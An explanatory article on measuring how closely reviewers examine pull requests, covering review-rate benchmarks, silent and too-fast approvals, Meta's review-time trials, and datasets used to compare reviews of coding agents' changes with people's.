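# Measuring review depth and detecting rubber-stamp approvals in pull request data

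## What a pull request records about its review

In code review, developers other than the author check a change to a program before it joins the main codebase. On platforms such as GitHub, the author proposes the change by opening a pull request (PR), a page that shows which lines would change and gathers the discussion about them. Engineers at Meta call this a diff. Colleagues comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it, someone merges it, and the platform keeps a dated record of most of these actions. Researchers and engineering teams use the records to judge how closely people examine changes. Their judgments matter more now that coding agents write many of the changes people approve. These agents are AI systems that take a task, edit the code and often open the pull request too.

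An approval records a decision but not how much reading went into it. Anyone who wants to know that has to infer it from other traces.

Early software inspection was a formal procedure built around a meeting. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, attribute the move away from it to agile methods and distributed teams. Its replacement is called "modern code review", a term that Cohen coined and Bacchelli and Bird popularized in 2013. Reviewers now use a tool to look at small changes, early and often, in their own time. This removed much of the inefficiency of inspection, but it also made attention harder to observe. A meeting puts people in front of the code for a known length of time, while a reviewer working alone leaves a record only of what they type or click.

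### From opening to merge

*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues) surveys 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025 and divides code review into six steps: creating the change, assigning reviewers, commenting, revising, approving and merging. An invented example shows what GitHub records at each step.

At nine on Monday, a developer opens a pull request that changes how an online shop calculates tax. The record now holds the author's account, the creation time, a description and two commits (saved sets of edits). According to GitHub's list of data fields, it also holds the number of added and deleted lines, both in total and for each file. This pull request adds 120 lines and deletes 30, for a total of 150 changed lines. The developer asks a colleague for a review, and the request is added to the timeline. If the pull request had begun as a draft, the timeline would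 also show when the author marked it ready. Measuring delay from creation would then count the drafting time as waiting.

In the afternoon the colleague writes an inline comment, which the platform ties to a file and a line, and a general comment on the pull request as a whole. Inline comments form threads, and the record shows whether someone marked a thread as resolved and who did so.

The colleague then submits a review with one of the three verdicts defined in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, "request changes" flags problems the author should address first, and "comment" gives feedback without doing either. The stored review contains the reviewer's account, the verdict (its "state"), any summary text, the submission time and the identifier of one commit. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the manual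 for programs that read and write these records, a "request changes" or "comment" review must include text, but an approval need not. Nobody can delete a submitted review, but its summary text remains editable.

Our colleague requests changes. The author pushes a third commit that evening, and the colleague approves at eleven on Tuesday. The approval names a commit, but the colleague may not have read that version. When a program submits a review without specifying a commit, GitHub fills in the most recent one. A reviewer who read Monday's version and approved on Tuesday could therefore be recorded as having reviewed code they never opened.

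Developers can also add code after the approval. GitHub can cancel approvals when the author pushes new commits, but only if the repository has turned that setting on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without it, a developer can get one version approved and merge another. Comparing the commit named in the last approval with the last commit before the merge catches this, and is one of the few checks on review that doesn't require guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

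Finally, when someone merges the pull request, the platform records who merged it and when. A merge does not imply an approval. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that a request for changes is purely informational unless a repository rule enforces it, and that owners and administrators can merge without any approving review.

### What leaves no trace

Public pull request data doesn't record whether reviewers read the code or which files they opened. GitHub lets reviewers mark each file as "Viewed" and records the last commit each person has seen. But its documented data fields give this information only for "the viewer", meaning the account making the query, so researchers can't retrieve it for other reviewers.

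Much of the more demanding work is also missing from the record. A reviewer may run the code locally, discuss the design with the author in chat, or ask an AI assistant to explain a commit, but the pull request won't show this unless the reviewer mentions it. GitHub shows a review's inline comments only to the reviewer until they submit the review, and discards the comments if they abandon it. A reviewer who drafts six objections, realizes that all six rest on a misreading, and discards them before approving leaves the same record as one who drafted none.

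Inline comments are a partial exception, because the platform stores when the reviewer first drafted each one as well as when it was published. The earliest draft time sets a limit on how late the reviewer could have started reading. If the colleague in the example drafted a comment at 13:20 and submitted the review at 14:00, the review spanned at least forty minutes, though the colleague may not have been working on it the whole time. An approval without inline comments has no draft times, so it gives no such limit.

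Pull request timestamps mostly measure review latency, the time from a stated start (usually opening) to a review, approval or merge. Latency includes nights, meetings and work on other people's pull requests. The standard record does not contain active review time, which is the time a reviewer actually spent viewing or working on the change. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), which looked for evidence of testing in pull requests, cautions that people may record a check elsewhere, so its absence from the pull request does not show that nobody carried it out. The same caution applies to evidence that a reviewer read the change.

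### Depth, coverage, efficiency and effectiveness

Review depth is the amount of attention a reviewer gives to a change. Nobody can observe this attention directly, so every measure of depth is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in its place. It is easy to confuse depth with related quantities, which are often easier to count.

Review coverage is the share of merged changes that received any review. A team can have complete coverage but no depth if someone approves every change without reading it. Efficiency is how much code a reviewer gets through in a given time. Effectiveness is how many of the problems in a change the reviewer catches. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats efficiency, depth and effectiveness as separate aspects of how thoroughly a team reviews.

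Suppose a developer opens a 150-line pull request at nine, and an expert in that part of the system starts reviewing it at 11:20. She reads every line, traces the calling code, runs the tests, finds nothing wrong and approves at noon without commenting. Her review depth is high and her efficiency is 225 lines an hour. If the change was sound, her effectiveness is undefined rather than poor, because there were no problems to catch. Suppose instead that a colleague clears a notification at 11:59 and clicks "approve" a few seconds later. In both cases, the platform stores one approval at noon, with no text or comments. Dividing the changed lines by the time since opening gives the same wrong review rate for both, 50 lines an hour.

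A review can also take little attention and still be very effective. For example, a reviewer opens a change, notices a password in the first file, requests changes and closes the page. This review would look respectable in most statistics because it would show a comment, a request for changes and a follow-up commit.

### Rubber stamps and silent approvals

A rubber-stamp approval is an approval given without meaningful examination of the change. Pull request data cannot establish whether an approval was a rubber stamp, because it doesn't record how the reviewer examined the change. A silent approval is one with no written text or comment, which a program can find by selecting reviews with the state "approved", an empty summary and no inline comments. The count of silent approvals depends on whether each review is classified alone or together with everything else the reviewer wrote on that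 pull request. If a reviewer requests changes on Monday and approves the corrected version without comment on Tuesday, the approval counts as silent only when reviews are classified alone.

Silence is evidence of a rubber stamp because people who have read a change are more likely to comment on it than people who haven't. The strength of that evidence depends on how often careful reviewers stay silent. In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 approvals are rubber stamps, 95% of the rubber stamps are silent, and half of the careful approvals are silent. That gives 190 silent rubber stamps and 400 silent careful approvals. A silent approval then has about a 32% chance of being a rubber stamp, up from 20% for approvals overall, and about two-thirds of silent approvals are still careful. If only 10% of careful approvals were silent, the chance would be about 70%. A count of silent approvals therefore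 means little without some idea of how often careful reviewers on that team comment on changes of that kind.

The other ten rubber stamps in the example have text. Typing "Looks good to me" takes a few keystrokes, and the approval then no longer counts as silent, even though the reviewer has read no more of the change.

### Telling which pull requests an agent wrote

To compare reviews of agents' work with reviews of people's work, researchers need to know which pull requests came from agents, and the platform has no reliable field for this. They rely on marks that the agents leave. Some agents act through their own bot account. Others identify themselves in the name of the branch (the separate line of work that holds the proposed commits) or through a label, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes. Others add a co-author trailer, a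 line at the end of a commit message that credits a further author. The tool Aider can leave just the suffix "(aider)" on the developer's own author name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found this suffix on 25,215 commits by 355 developers.

No single mark reliably identifies an AI tool. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) calls account names alone unreliable and combines them with signature phrases in the text. False positives are possible because Git, the version-control system underneath GitHub, does not authenticate trailers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that anyone can write a trailer and that a person's name can resemble a tool's. Such errors seem rare, since researchers for *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) inspected 500 commits they had labelled from author and co-author names and found every label correct.

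That check covered only commits that already had a label, so it gives no estimate of how many the search missed. Missed cases are probably the bigger problem. A developer may use an assistant that leaves no mark, and the pull request then ends up in the human group. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, therefore treats "human" as an inference from the absence of agent marks. If reviewers do treat agents and people differently, hidden agent work in the human group will tend to make the difference look smaller than it is.

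Many of the studies use the AIDev dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests written by five agents in 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. Most have only basic fields such as title, status and timestamps. The dataset includes reviews, comments and commits for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). This subset contains 28,875 reviews, 19,450 inline comments and 39,122 general comments, and its pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025.

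In the table below, the search rules for the first release come from Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. The descriptions of the accounts that the agents use come from Russo and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), and the counts for the curated subset come from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

| Agent | Mark used in the search | Search starts | Account that opens the PR | PRs in the curated subset |
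|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | 16 May 2025 | Developer's | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/", plus Copilot's login | 1 January 2025 | Bot | 4,970 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24 December 2024 | Bot | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 | Mostly the developer's | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | The phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | Developer's | 459 |

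Codex accounts for 65% of the subset, and its pull requests all date from roughly the first eleven weeks after its release. An average over all of AIDev therefore mostly describes how people handled one new product in the early summer of 2025. Claude Code accounts for just over 1% and barely affects the average.

The column on accounts matters for any measure that depends on who reviewed what. When Devin opens a pull request from its bot account and the developer who assigned the task approves it, the record shows an author and a separate reviewer. When the same developer uses Codex, the pull request appears under the developer's own name, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. GitHub also prevents a developer who assigned an issue to Copilot from approving the resulting pull request. A simple count of approvals will therefore differ across the three cases, even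 though the human involvement may be identical. Agents can also submit approvals through people's accounts, so a person's name on an approval does not prove that the person submitted it.

The share of pull requests counted as reviewed depends on the definition of a review. In the curated subset, Russo found that 39.7% of agent pull requests, merged or not, drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, while 24.2% received a formal review. Both figures include activity by bots.

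AIDev's data on human pull requests is weaker. The first release included 6,628 from popular repositories for comparison, but Dautovi and Wu did not think the dataset provided a comparable human group, so they assembled their own, matching on repository, date and approximate size. They found no eligible human counterpart for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests they sampled. Russo instead took up to 200 recent pull requests per repository and removed those with a known agent or bot mark. Two studies that use the same agent data can therefore disagree about how human pull requests fare because they selected different ones.

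## Time to approval relative to the size of the change

If a reviewer approves 400 changed lines two minutes after they appear, most people would guess that the reviewer didn't read them. The review rate puts a number on that guess. It divides the size of the change by the time the review took, usually in lines per hour:

*review rate = changed lines ÷ review time*

Without a record of reading time, analysts have to substitute another interval, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

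The review rate for a single pull request can differ thirtyfold depending on how review time is measured. For example, a developer might open a 400-line pull request at 09:00 and push the last commit at 13:50, and a colleague might approve it at 14:00. Counted from the opening, the review took five hours, or 80 lines an hour. Counted from the last push, it took ten minutes, or 2,400 lines an hour. If the review tool also logs that the colleague had the page in view for 40 minutes, the rate by that measure is 600 lines an hour.

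The time from opening a pull request to its approval measures latency, including any time the author spent revising the code. It nearly always overstates reading time, so it makes reviewers look slower and more careful than they were.

Starting the clock at the last push excludes most of the waiting, but also any reading the colleague did in the morning. Suppose they read the whole change at eleven, asked for one fix, and had only ten new lines to check at 13:50. Ten minutes is plenty for that, but the figure of 2,400 lines per hour counts all 400 lines as if they were read in those ten minutes. An analyst who uses this clock should count only the lines that differ from the version the reviewer had already seen.

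Viewing logs come closest to measuring active review time. They can still include time when the page is open but the reviewer is doing something else, and they miss any reading the reviewer does in a code editor.

### Where the recommended speeds come from

The usual benchmarks for review rate come from research on inspections, some of it fifty years old. In *Design and Code Inspections*, Fagan (1976) described the formal procedure he had developed at IBM and gave two rates for systems programming: 125 lines an hour for each participant's private preparation and 150 lines an hour for the team meeting. At those rates, each participant would need more than three hours to prepare for our 400-line change, and the meeting would take two hours and forty minutes. The team would have to split the meeting, because Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours.

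He offered these numbers for scheduling, called them conservative, and expected projects to replace them with figures from their own history. His paper also shows how much the rates can vary. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspecting the code of a business application prepared at 709 lines an hour and held its inspection meetings at 539. The design and code inspections together still caught 82% of the errors that anyone found up to six months into use. A review rate of 500 lines an hour would therefore be far too fast by his scheduling numbers, though it would have been ordinary for the Aetna team.

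Later researchers tied review speed to results more directly. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, related effort per thousand lines to effectiveness, using data from several hundred inspections and later testing, and derived recommended rates from that relation. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs written under the Personal Software Process, in which developers follow defined steps and review their own work. Review rate affected the share of defects removed even after they controlled for the developer's ability. Developers who kept to the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their own code, but still missed a large share.

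The figures closest to today's practice come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months using a tool made by SmartBear. The tool logged lines, person-hours and defects for 2,500 reviews. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary on AgileConnection, recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and says that above 1,000 lines an hour the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code. The blogger Conley quotes the full account as finding that above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

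The advice to slow down is sensible, but the cutoff of 1,000 lines an hour is less well supported than it looks. SmartBear judged effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, so the line count is used to calculate both density and speed. The summary reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. If that held at every speed, density would be 50 at 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. That is a smooth decline with no threshold at 1,000, and a reviewer at that speed would still find a defect every four minutes. The steady hourly figure also bothered Conley, because one would expect it to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

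Low defect density doesn't always mean low attention, either. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found barely any defects in those changes. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews to see whether the notes had made the reviewers less careful. It concluded that the authors had mostly caught their own mistakes while writing the notes.

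### Why latency mostly measures waiting

All of these speeds are calculated from the time people spent working on the code. Public pull request data records latency instead, which is surprisingly weakly related to how much there is to read.

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) compared size with time to merge for 826,259 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. The rank correlation was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that the largest changes always took longest and 0 that the two orderings were unrelated. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across ten programming languages and barely varied by day of the week. Larger changes should have taken clearly longer if reading took up most of the time to merge. The median change had 22 lines and the median time to merge was 17 hours. A pull request with both of those values would have a review rate of 1.3 lines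 an hour, which is far slower than anyone reads.

Measuring time to approval instead of time to merge made almost no difference to the correlation with change size. In eight datasets from Gerrit and Phabricator, two review tools that record when a reviewer accepts a change, the correlation between size and time to acceptance was between 0.11 and 0.32. GitHub data couldn't be used for this comparison at the time because few projects used its approval feature consistently.

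In a companion study, *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) divided 350,043 Gerrit and Phabricator reviews into stages. At Mozilla, the median change had 26 lines, and the median time was about 5 hours to a first response, 14 to acceptance and 46 to merging. In the four projects on Phabricator, where someone has to start the merge by hand, the typical review spent 29% to 63% of its total time waiting to be merged after a reviewer had accepted the change. Time to merge therefore includes a long wait after the reviewer has finished.

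The hours before the first response are harder to explain. The researchers read a sample of reviews in which that response took more than a working day, and found a stated reason for the delay in only 2% of them. The timestamps are the same whether the reviewer started late and worked quickly or started early and worked slowly.

Meta ran into the same problem despite having far richer data on its own staff. In *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022) built a model to predict how long a diff would spend in review. Its strongest predictor was the day of the week, because diffs submitted near the weekend may wait until Monday. Once the researchers removed weekends, the remaining features, including diff size and the number of meetings on reviewers' calendars, had little predictive power. They gave up on prediction and recommended a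 fixed threshold for reminding reviewers.

### Meta's goal and guardrail

Meta wanted faster reviews without encouraging people to skim, so it measured waiting time and viewing time separately. The first measure, Time In Review, is the total time a diff is with its reviewers, excluding any time it is back with the author. In the example above, if the colleague asked for a fix at 11:00 and the author returned the code at 13:50, Time In Review would be two hours and ten minutes, although five hours passed in total.

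In early 2021, Meta's median Time In Review was a few hours, which the team thought was fairly good, but the slowest quarter of diffs could take as much as a day. In a company survey, developers were less satisfied with code review the longer their own slowest quarter of diffs took. Meta therefore set out to reduce the 75th percentile of Time In Review, the time within which three-quarters of diffs complete review.

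A team that pursues only this goal could meet it by approving diffs without reading them. Meta guarded against this by also measuring Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff. Suppose a diff waits 20 hours and then gets 15 minutes of reading. If the reviewer skims it for one minute instead, Time In Review falls by about 1%, which is too little to notice, while Eyeball Time falls by 93%.

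Meta then tested its tools in randomized trials, with Time In Review as a goal or a guardrail and viewing time as a guardrail. The first tool, NudgeBot, sends a chat message to the reviewers most likely to act on a diff that has sat untouched for 24 hours. According to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of Meta's paper, the trial kept developers who often reviewed each other's work in the same group so that nudged reviewers would not also speed up diffs in the comparison group. Average time to a first comment or action fell by 9.9%, and the share of diffs open for more than three days by 11.9%.

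*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three more trials, all of tools that suggest reviewers for a diff. The first tool suggested people who were more likely to review the diff, and the second steered work away from busy reviewers. The third handled diffs that authors had sent to a whole team. Because everyone on a team can assume that a colleague will review such a diff, the tool assigned it to one person, chosen at random from the three best matches.

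Eyeball Time was still in use in 2026, when *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reported trials at Meta meant to get more scrutiny for the diffs that a model rated most likely to cause an incident. In one trial, Meta assigned an extra reviewer to these diffs and warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. In the next, it did the same but chose the extra reviewer with a model tuned for recent experience with the code.

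| Change tested | Size of trial | Effect on elapsed time | Effect on viewing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders about stale diffs | About 31,000 developers | Time In Review down 6.8% | No significant drop | DX |
| More accurate reviewer suggestions | 82,000 diffs | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.58) | Rigby and colleagues |
| Suggestions that balance workload | 28,000 authors | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.85) | Rigby and colleagues |
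| One named reviewer for team-only diffs | 12,500 authors | Time In Review down 11.6% | No significant change (p = 0.37) | Rigby and colleagues |
| Extra reviewer and warning on risky diffs | 15,794 diffs | Publication to merge up 0.45% | Up 0.97% | Paraspatki and colleagues |
| Better-matched extra reviewer | 5,372 diffs | No significant change | Up 10.8% | Paraspatki and colleagues |

The reminders and the named reviewer both shortened reviews with no detectable loss of viewing time, as expected if they mostly cut waiting. This is good evidence that a company can speed up review without making people read less, but weaker evidence that nobody skimmed. Rigby and colleagues give p-values for viewing time but no estimate of the change or its margin of error, so we can't tell how large a drop the trials could have missed. They also counted a result as significant only when p was below 0.01,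 a threshold that NudgeBot's 6.8% (p = 0.049) would not have met. A strict threshold reduces false positives, but it makes harm harder to detect in a guardrail metric like viewing time. Average viewing time can also stay flat if some reviewers stop reading while others read more.

In the extra-reviewer trial, total viewing time rose by less than 1%. This total includes everyone who looks at the diff, so another person reading the whole change should have raised it substantially. The added reviewer may often have replaced someone who would have looked anyway, or may have only glanced at the diff. The following trial, with better-matched reviewers, was more encouraging.

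Meta's Next Reviewable Diff tool, which offers reviewers another diff as soon as they finish one, seems more likely than Meta's other tools to encourage skimming. Meta reports a 17% rise in review actions per day but gives no Eyeball Time result for the tool. The rise could mean that reviewers lose less time between reviews or that they spend less time on each one.

Few outsiders can repeat any of this, because GitHub's public data has no equivalent of Eyeball Time. Rigby and colleagues point out that other projects could easily add such a timer to their review tools, and that SmartBear's tool has had one since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change.

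### Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the change

Ordinary timestamps can support a cruder version of SmartBear's check. The time between opening and approval is a poor estimate of reading time, but it is a good upper limit if the reviewer first sees the code when the pull request opens. Dividing the number of changed lines by that time gives the slowest speed at which the reviewer could have read the whole change, so if that speed is impossibly fast, they didn't read all of it.

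Suppose the colleague approves the 400-line change 90 seconds after it opens. To read it all, they would have had to read at least 16,000 lines an hour, or more than four lines a second, and faster still if they spent part of the 90 seconds on something else. A long interval, however, doesn't show that the colleague read the change. They could ignore the notification until after lunch and then approve without opening a file, and the approval would pass the test because the interval is several hours.

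The analyst also has to choose a maximum review speed. SmartBear's 1,000 lines an hour allows 3.6 seconds per line. At that speed, a 22-line change, the median on GitHub in the merge-time study, takes 79 seconds to review, so a rubber stamp given two minutes after the pull request opens would pass the test. A 5,000-line change takes five hours, so an approval the same morning would fail. Since the 1,000 figure was itself a judgment, a cautious analyst would set the limit several times higher, even though the test would then catch fewer cases.

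Some evidence suggests that large changes do get quick approvals. Kudrjavets and colleagues used the Gerrit and Phabricator data to measure how often a reviewer's first response was to accept the change. The share fell as changes grew, but rose again from about 180 lines upward. They suggest that engineers may review lightly beyond a certain size, and leave testing this to later research.

Another possibility is that many large changes don't need line-by-line reading. In the merge-time study, Kudrjavets and colleagues classified 100 unusually large pull requests by hand. Only 31 consisted of new code. Another 25 were major refactorings such as moves and renames, 12 ported existing changes to another version of the software, 8 updated dependencies, 6 merged branches and 4 deleted dead code. The too-fast test is most sensitive on large changes, where the line count is also most misleading.

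Generated files are the easiest exception to handle. For example, a lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses. Updating one library can rewrite hundreds of lines in this file, and no one expects a reviewer to read them. An analyst can use the per-file line counts to subtract the lines in known types of generated files before computing the rate.

Line counts can overstate how much a reviewer has to check. When a developer moves a 150-line function from one file to another, the platform counts 150 deletions and 150 additions, although the reviewer may only need to confirm that the function didn't change. A one-character edit also counts as two changed lines. Kudrjavets and colleagues used a tool that recognizes edited lines but not moved blocks.

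A legitimate re-approval can fail the test. If a repository cancels approvals whenever new commits arrive, a developer who rebases a branch (reapplies its commits on top of the latest main version) needs a new approval, which the reviewer may reasonably give within seconds. In 16% to 46% of reviews in the Phabricator projects, authors updated the code after a reviewer had accepted it, mostly to make improvements or resolve conflicts with other people's changes. An analyst should count only the differences between the new version and the one the reviewer last approved.

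The last exception is a reviewer who knew the code before the pull request existed. They may have written it with the author, read it on a shared branch, or reviewed it as part of a larger pull request that the author later split up. They could therefore have spent longer reading the code than the time between opening and approval. Occasionally the description mentions the earlier work, or a commit credits the reviewer as co-author. Otherwise someone has to ask the reviewer, which is practical for a manager with five flagged approvals but not for a researcher with thousands.

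## Approvals without comments

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), an analysis of 77,949 merged pull requests on GitHub, found only 509 approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the change. In the same data, 62% of approvals contained no words. Checking for approvals without words therefore flags far more of them than checking for impossible speed, but it also flags many careful ones.

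The silent approval rate is the number of approvals without comments divided by a total. Analysts differ over what to count and what to divide by, and their choice can more than double the rate.

### What to count and what to divide by

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month, each with at most one approval:

| What happened before the merge | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No review | 20 |
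| Approval, with no words anywhere | 30 |
| Approval with only "LGTM" (looks good to me) | 10 |
| Discussion, then approval with a blank click | 25 |
| Approval with real text | 15 |

In 30 of the 100 merged pull requests, someone approved and nobody commented. That is 30% of merges, or 37.5% of the 80 approved pull requests. An analyst who checks only whether the approval itself contains text would also count the 25 blank approvals that followed a discussion, for 55 of 80 approvals (69%). An analyst who treats "LGTM" as equivalent to silence would instead add those ten pull requests to the original 30, for 40% of merges.

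The 69% is the worst guide to review depth because it includes approvals that only confirm a requested fix. Dividing by merges is flawed too, because the rate falls when people skip review. If the team made approval compulsory and reviewers approved the 20 unreviewed pull requests without commenting, silent cases would rise from 30% to 50% of merges and from 69% to 75% of approvals, even though no pull request would get less attention than before.

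Company size has a similar effect. According to Graphite's *Engineers at smaller companies are more likely to skip code review*, companies with five or fewer people committing code merge over half of their pull requests without any review, compared with under 5% at companies with 200 or more. Because fewer than half of merges at the smaller companies are reviewed, silent approvals must make up less than half of merges there, even if reviewers never comment. Comparisons between teams are safer when they divide silent approvals by approved pull requests and give the unreviewed share separately.

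When pull requests have several approvers, analysts also have to choose whether to count silent approvals or silent pull requests. If two people approve and only one of them comments, the first method counts one of the two approvals as silent, while the second doesn't count the pull request as silent.

### Anti-patterns and smells

Researchers named superficial approval before they had a good way to count it. In *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues described five "anti-patterns", or common practices that work badly, and looked for them in 100 randomly chosen reviews from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project. Three researchers read each review separately, typically for 5 to 25 minutes, and the team found at least one anti-pattern in 67 of the 100.

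Two of the five anti-patterns involve a lack of attention. The researchers found low review participation in 32 reviews. Its symptoms are no reviewer besides the author, few or short comments, and slow feedback. They found shallow review in 14, where reviewers commented only on minor matters such as code style, or left no inline comments on a complex change. With a sample of 100, the true share of shallow reviews could be from about 8% to 22%. The other three were confused reviewers, reviewers who disagreed, and toxic exchanges.

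In this catalogue, a lack of inline comments is a symptom of shallow review only if the change was complex. A silent-approval rate is easy to compute because it ignores complexity, but that also makes it hard to interpret. The readers agreed perfectly on low participation, which they could identify largely by counting, but somewhat less on shallow reviews, which required judgment.

*Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022) covers a much larger sample of 226,292 merged changes from eight open-source projects, four on Gerrit and four on GitHub. It examines them for seven "smells", or signs that a team may be departing from good practice. Doğan and Tüzün first compiled the list from 39 academic and practitioner sources and asked 32 experienced developers about the definitions and thresholds.

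| Smell | Detection rule | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of review | No reviewer, or only the author | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Review buddies | One person reviewed at least half of an author's changes (authors with 50 or more) | 30.5% of authors | 5.1% of authors |
| Ping-pong | More than three rounds between author and reviewer | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Sleeping review | More than 48 hours from creation to completion | 21.9% | 42.0% |
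| Missing context | No linked issue and no proper description | 32.7% | 34.3% |
| Large changeset | More than 500 changed lines | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| LGTM review | None | Not measured | Not measured |

Doğan and Tüzün define an LGTM review as one where the reviewer takes a lax look and approves directly. All 32 developers accepted the definition, and 31 of them rated the problem at least 3 out of 5 for importance. Doğan and Tüzün chose not to count these reviews because the developers seriously doubted that anyone could detect them accurately. One developer pointed out that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it immediately, which a detection rule would wrongly flag.

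At least one smell appeared in 72.2% of the reviews. Most of that figure comes from missing reviews, missing descriptions and delays. It includes no LGTM reviews, so it is not a measure of careless reviewing.

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) divided pull requests from five large projects into those with and without review comments, and judged by hand which reviews were superficial. Reviewers had left no comments on 64.7% of the pull requests, and superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common in that group as in the group with comments.

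This is fairly direct evidence that silence is related to inattention. If the ratio holds across all five projects, about 87% of the superficial reviews had no comments, so searching for reviews without comments would miss few of them. But we can't tell from the ratio how many silent reviews were superficial. It would be the same if 70% of silent reviews and 20% of commented ones were superficial, or if the figures were 7% and 2%. Some of the difference may also come from the method, since a person judging a review from its written record will tend to treat missing comments as a sign of carelessness.

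### Graphite's and Reviewsaur's figures

Two companies that sell code review tools have published their own silent-approval rates. Graphite's tool is for creating and reviewing pull requests, and Reviewsaur's gives reviewers a summary and a short quiz on each change. Both companies would benefit if readers decided that ordinary review is failing, so their definitions deserve a close look.

The headline figure in Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* combines two groups. In 46% of merged pull requests, reviewers approved without any general or inline comments. In another 19%, all the reviews together contained fewer than three words, most often "LGTM", a thumbs-up or a thank-you. The data starts in January 2023 and covers only active committers. Without that restriction, the 46% becomes 49%.

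The full breakdown is 46% with no comments, 16% with a discussion and a blank approval, and 36% approved directly with some text, which includes the 19%. That leaves only 2% for pull requests that nobody approved, which is surprisingly low given how often Graphite found that small companies skip review. Perhaps most of the data came from large companies. But Graphite also says it selected pull requests "without any reviews, comments, or change requests", and if it meant that literally, some of the 46% had no approval.

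Reviewsaur studied 261 active public repositories and counted a silent approval only if it came from a human other than the author. Before computing rates, it removed trivial pull requests, documentation-only changes, dependency updates and work by bots. Reviewsaur considers it correct to approve a three-line typo fix without comment.

Its figure of 62% is much higher than Graphite's 46%, but most of the gap comes from how each company counts, and the two figures may well describe much the same behavior. If each of Graphite's approved pull requests had one approval, then 46 + 16 = 62 out of every 98 approvals were blank, or 63%. The close match is partly coincidence, because the two companies used different filters and some of Graphite's pull requests had several approvers.

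Reviewsaur overstates its finding when it says that 62% of approvals leave no evidence that anyone engaged, though it accepts that silent reviewers may have read the code. In Graphite's breakdown, about a quarter of the blank approvals were on pull requests that also had comments or requests for changes. If Reviewsaur classified each approval without looking at the rest of the pull request, its 62% will include cases like these.

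### Did AI make silence more common?

Reviewsaur also examines whether AI coding tools had changed how people review. The original plan was to compare repositories that used AI with repositories that didn't, but 87% of the eligible ones contained configuration files for AI tools. The remaining 13% made a poor control group because their developers could have used assistants that leave no trace.

It instead compared each repository with its own past, using data from 2019, 2022 (just before ChatGPT's release) and 2026. Each comparison included only repositories with at least 30 eligible pull requests in both periods, and 41 repositories met that threshold in all three. The comparison between 2019 and 2022 served as a placebo test. If people had already been commenting less before AI arrived, approvals without comments should have become more common between those years too.

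| Silent approvals, same 41 repositories | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 56.6% | 50% | 63.8% |
| Change in level since the previous date | | −6.6 points | +13.8 points |
| Reported change within repositories | | −0.8 points | +8.4 points |

Reviewsaur describes the silent-approval rate as flat before 2022 based on the −0.8 figure, although the level fell by 6.6 points. Both figures could be right if they were medians, but not if they were simple averages over the 41 repositories, because the average change always equals the change in the average. For example, if three repositories had silent-approval rates of 40%, 57% and 80% in 2019, and 50%, 45% and 79% in 2022, the median rate would fall from 57% to 50%, but the individual changes would be +10, −12 and −1 points, with a median of only −1. The gap could also arise if the yearly levels pooled all the approvals, which would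 give busy repositories more weight.

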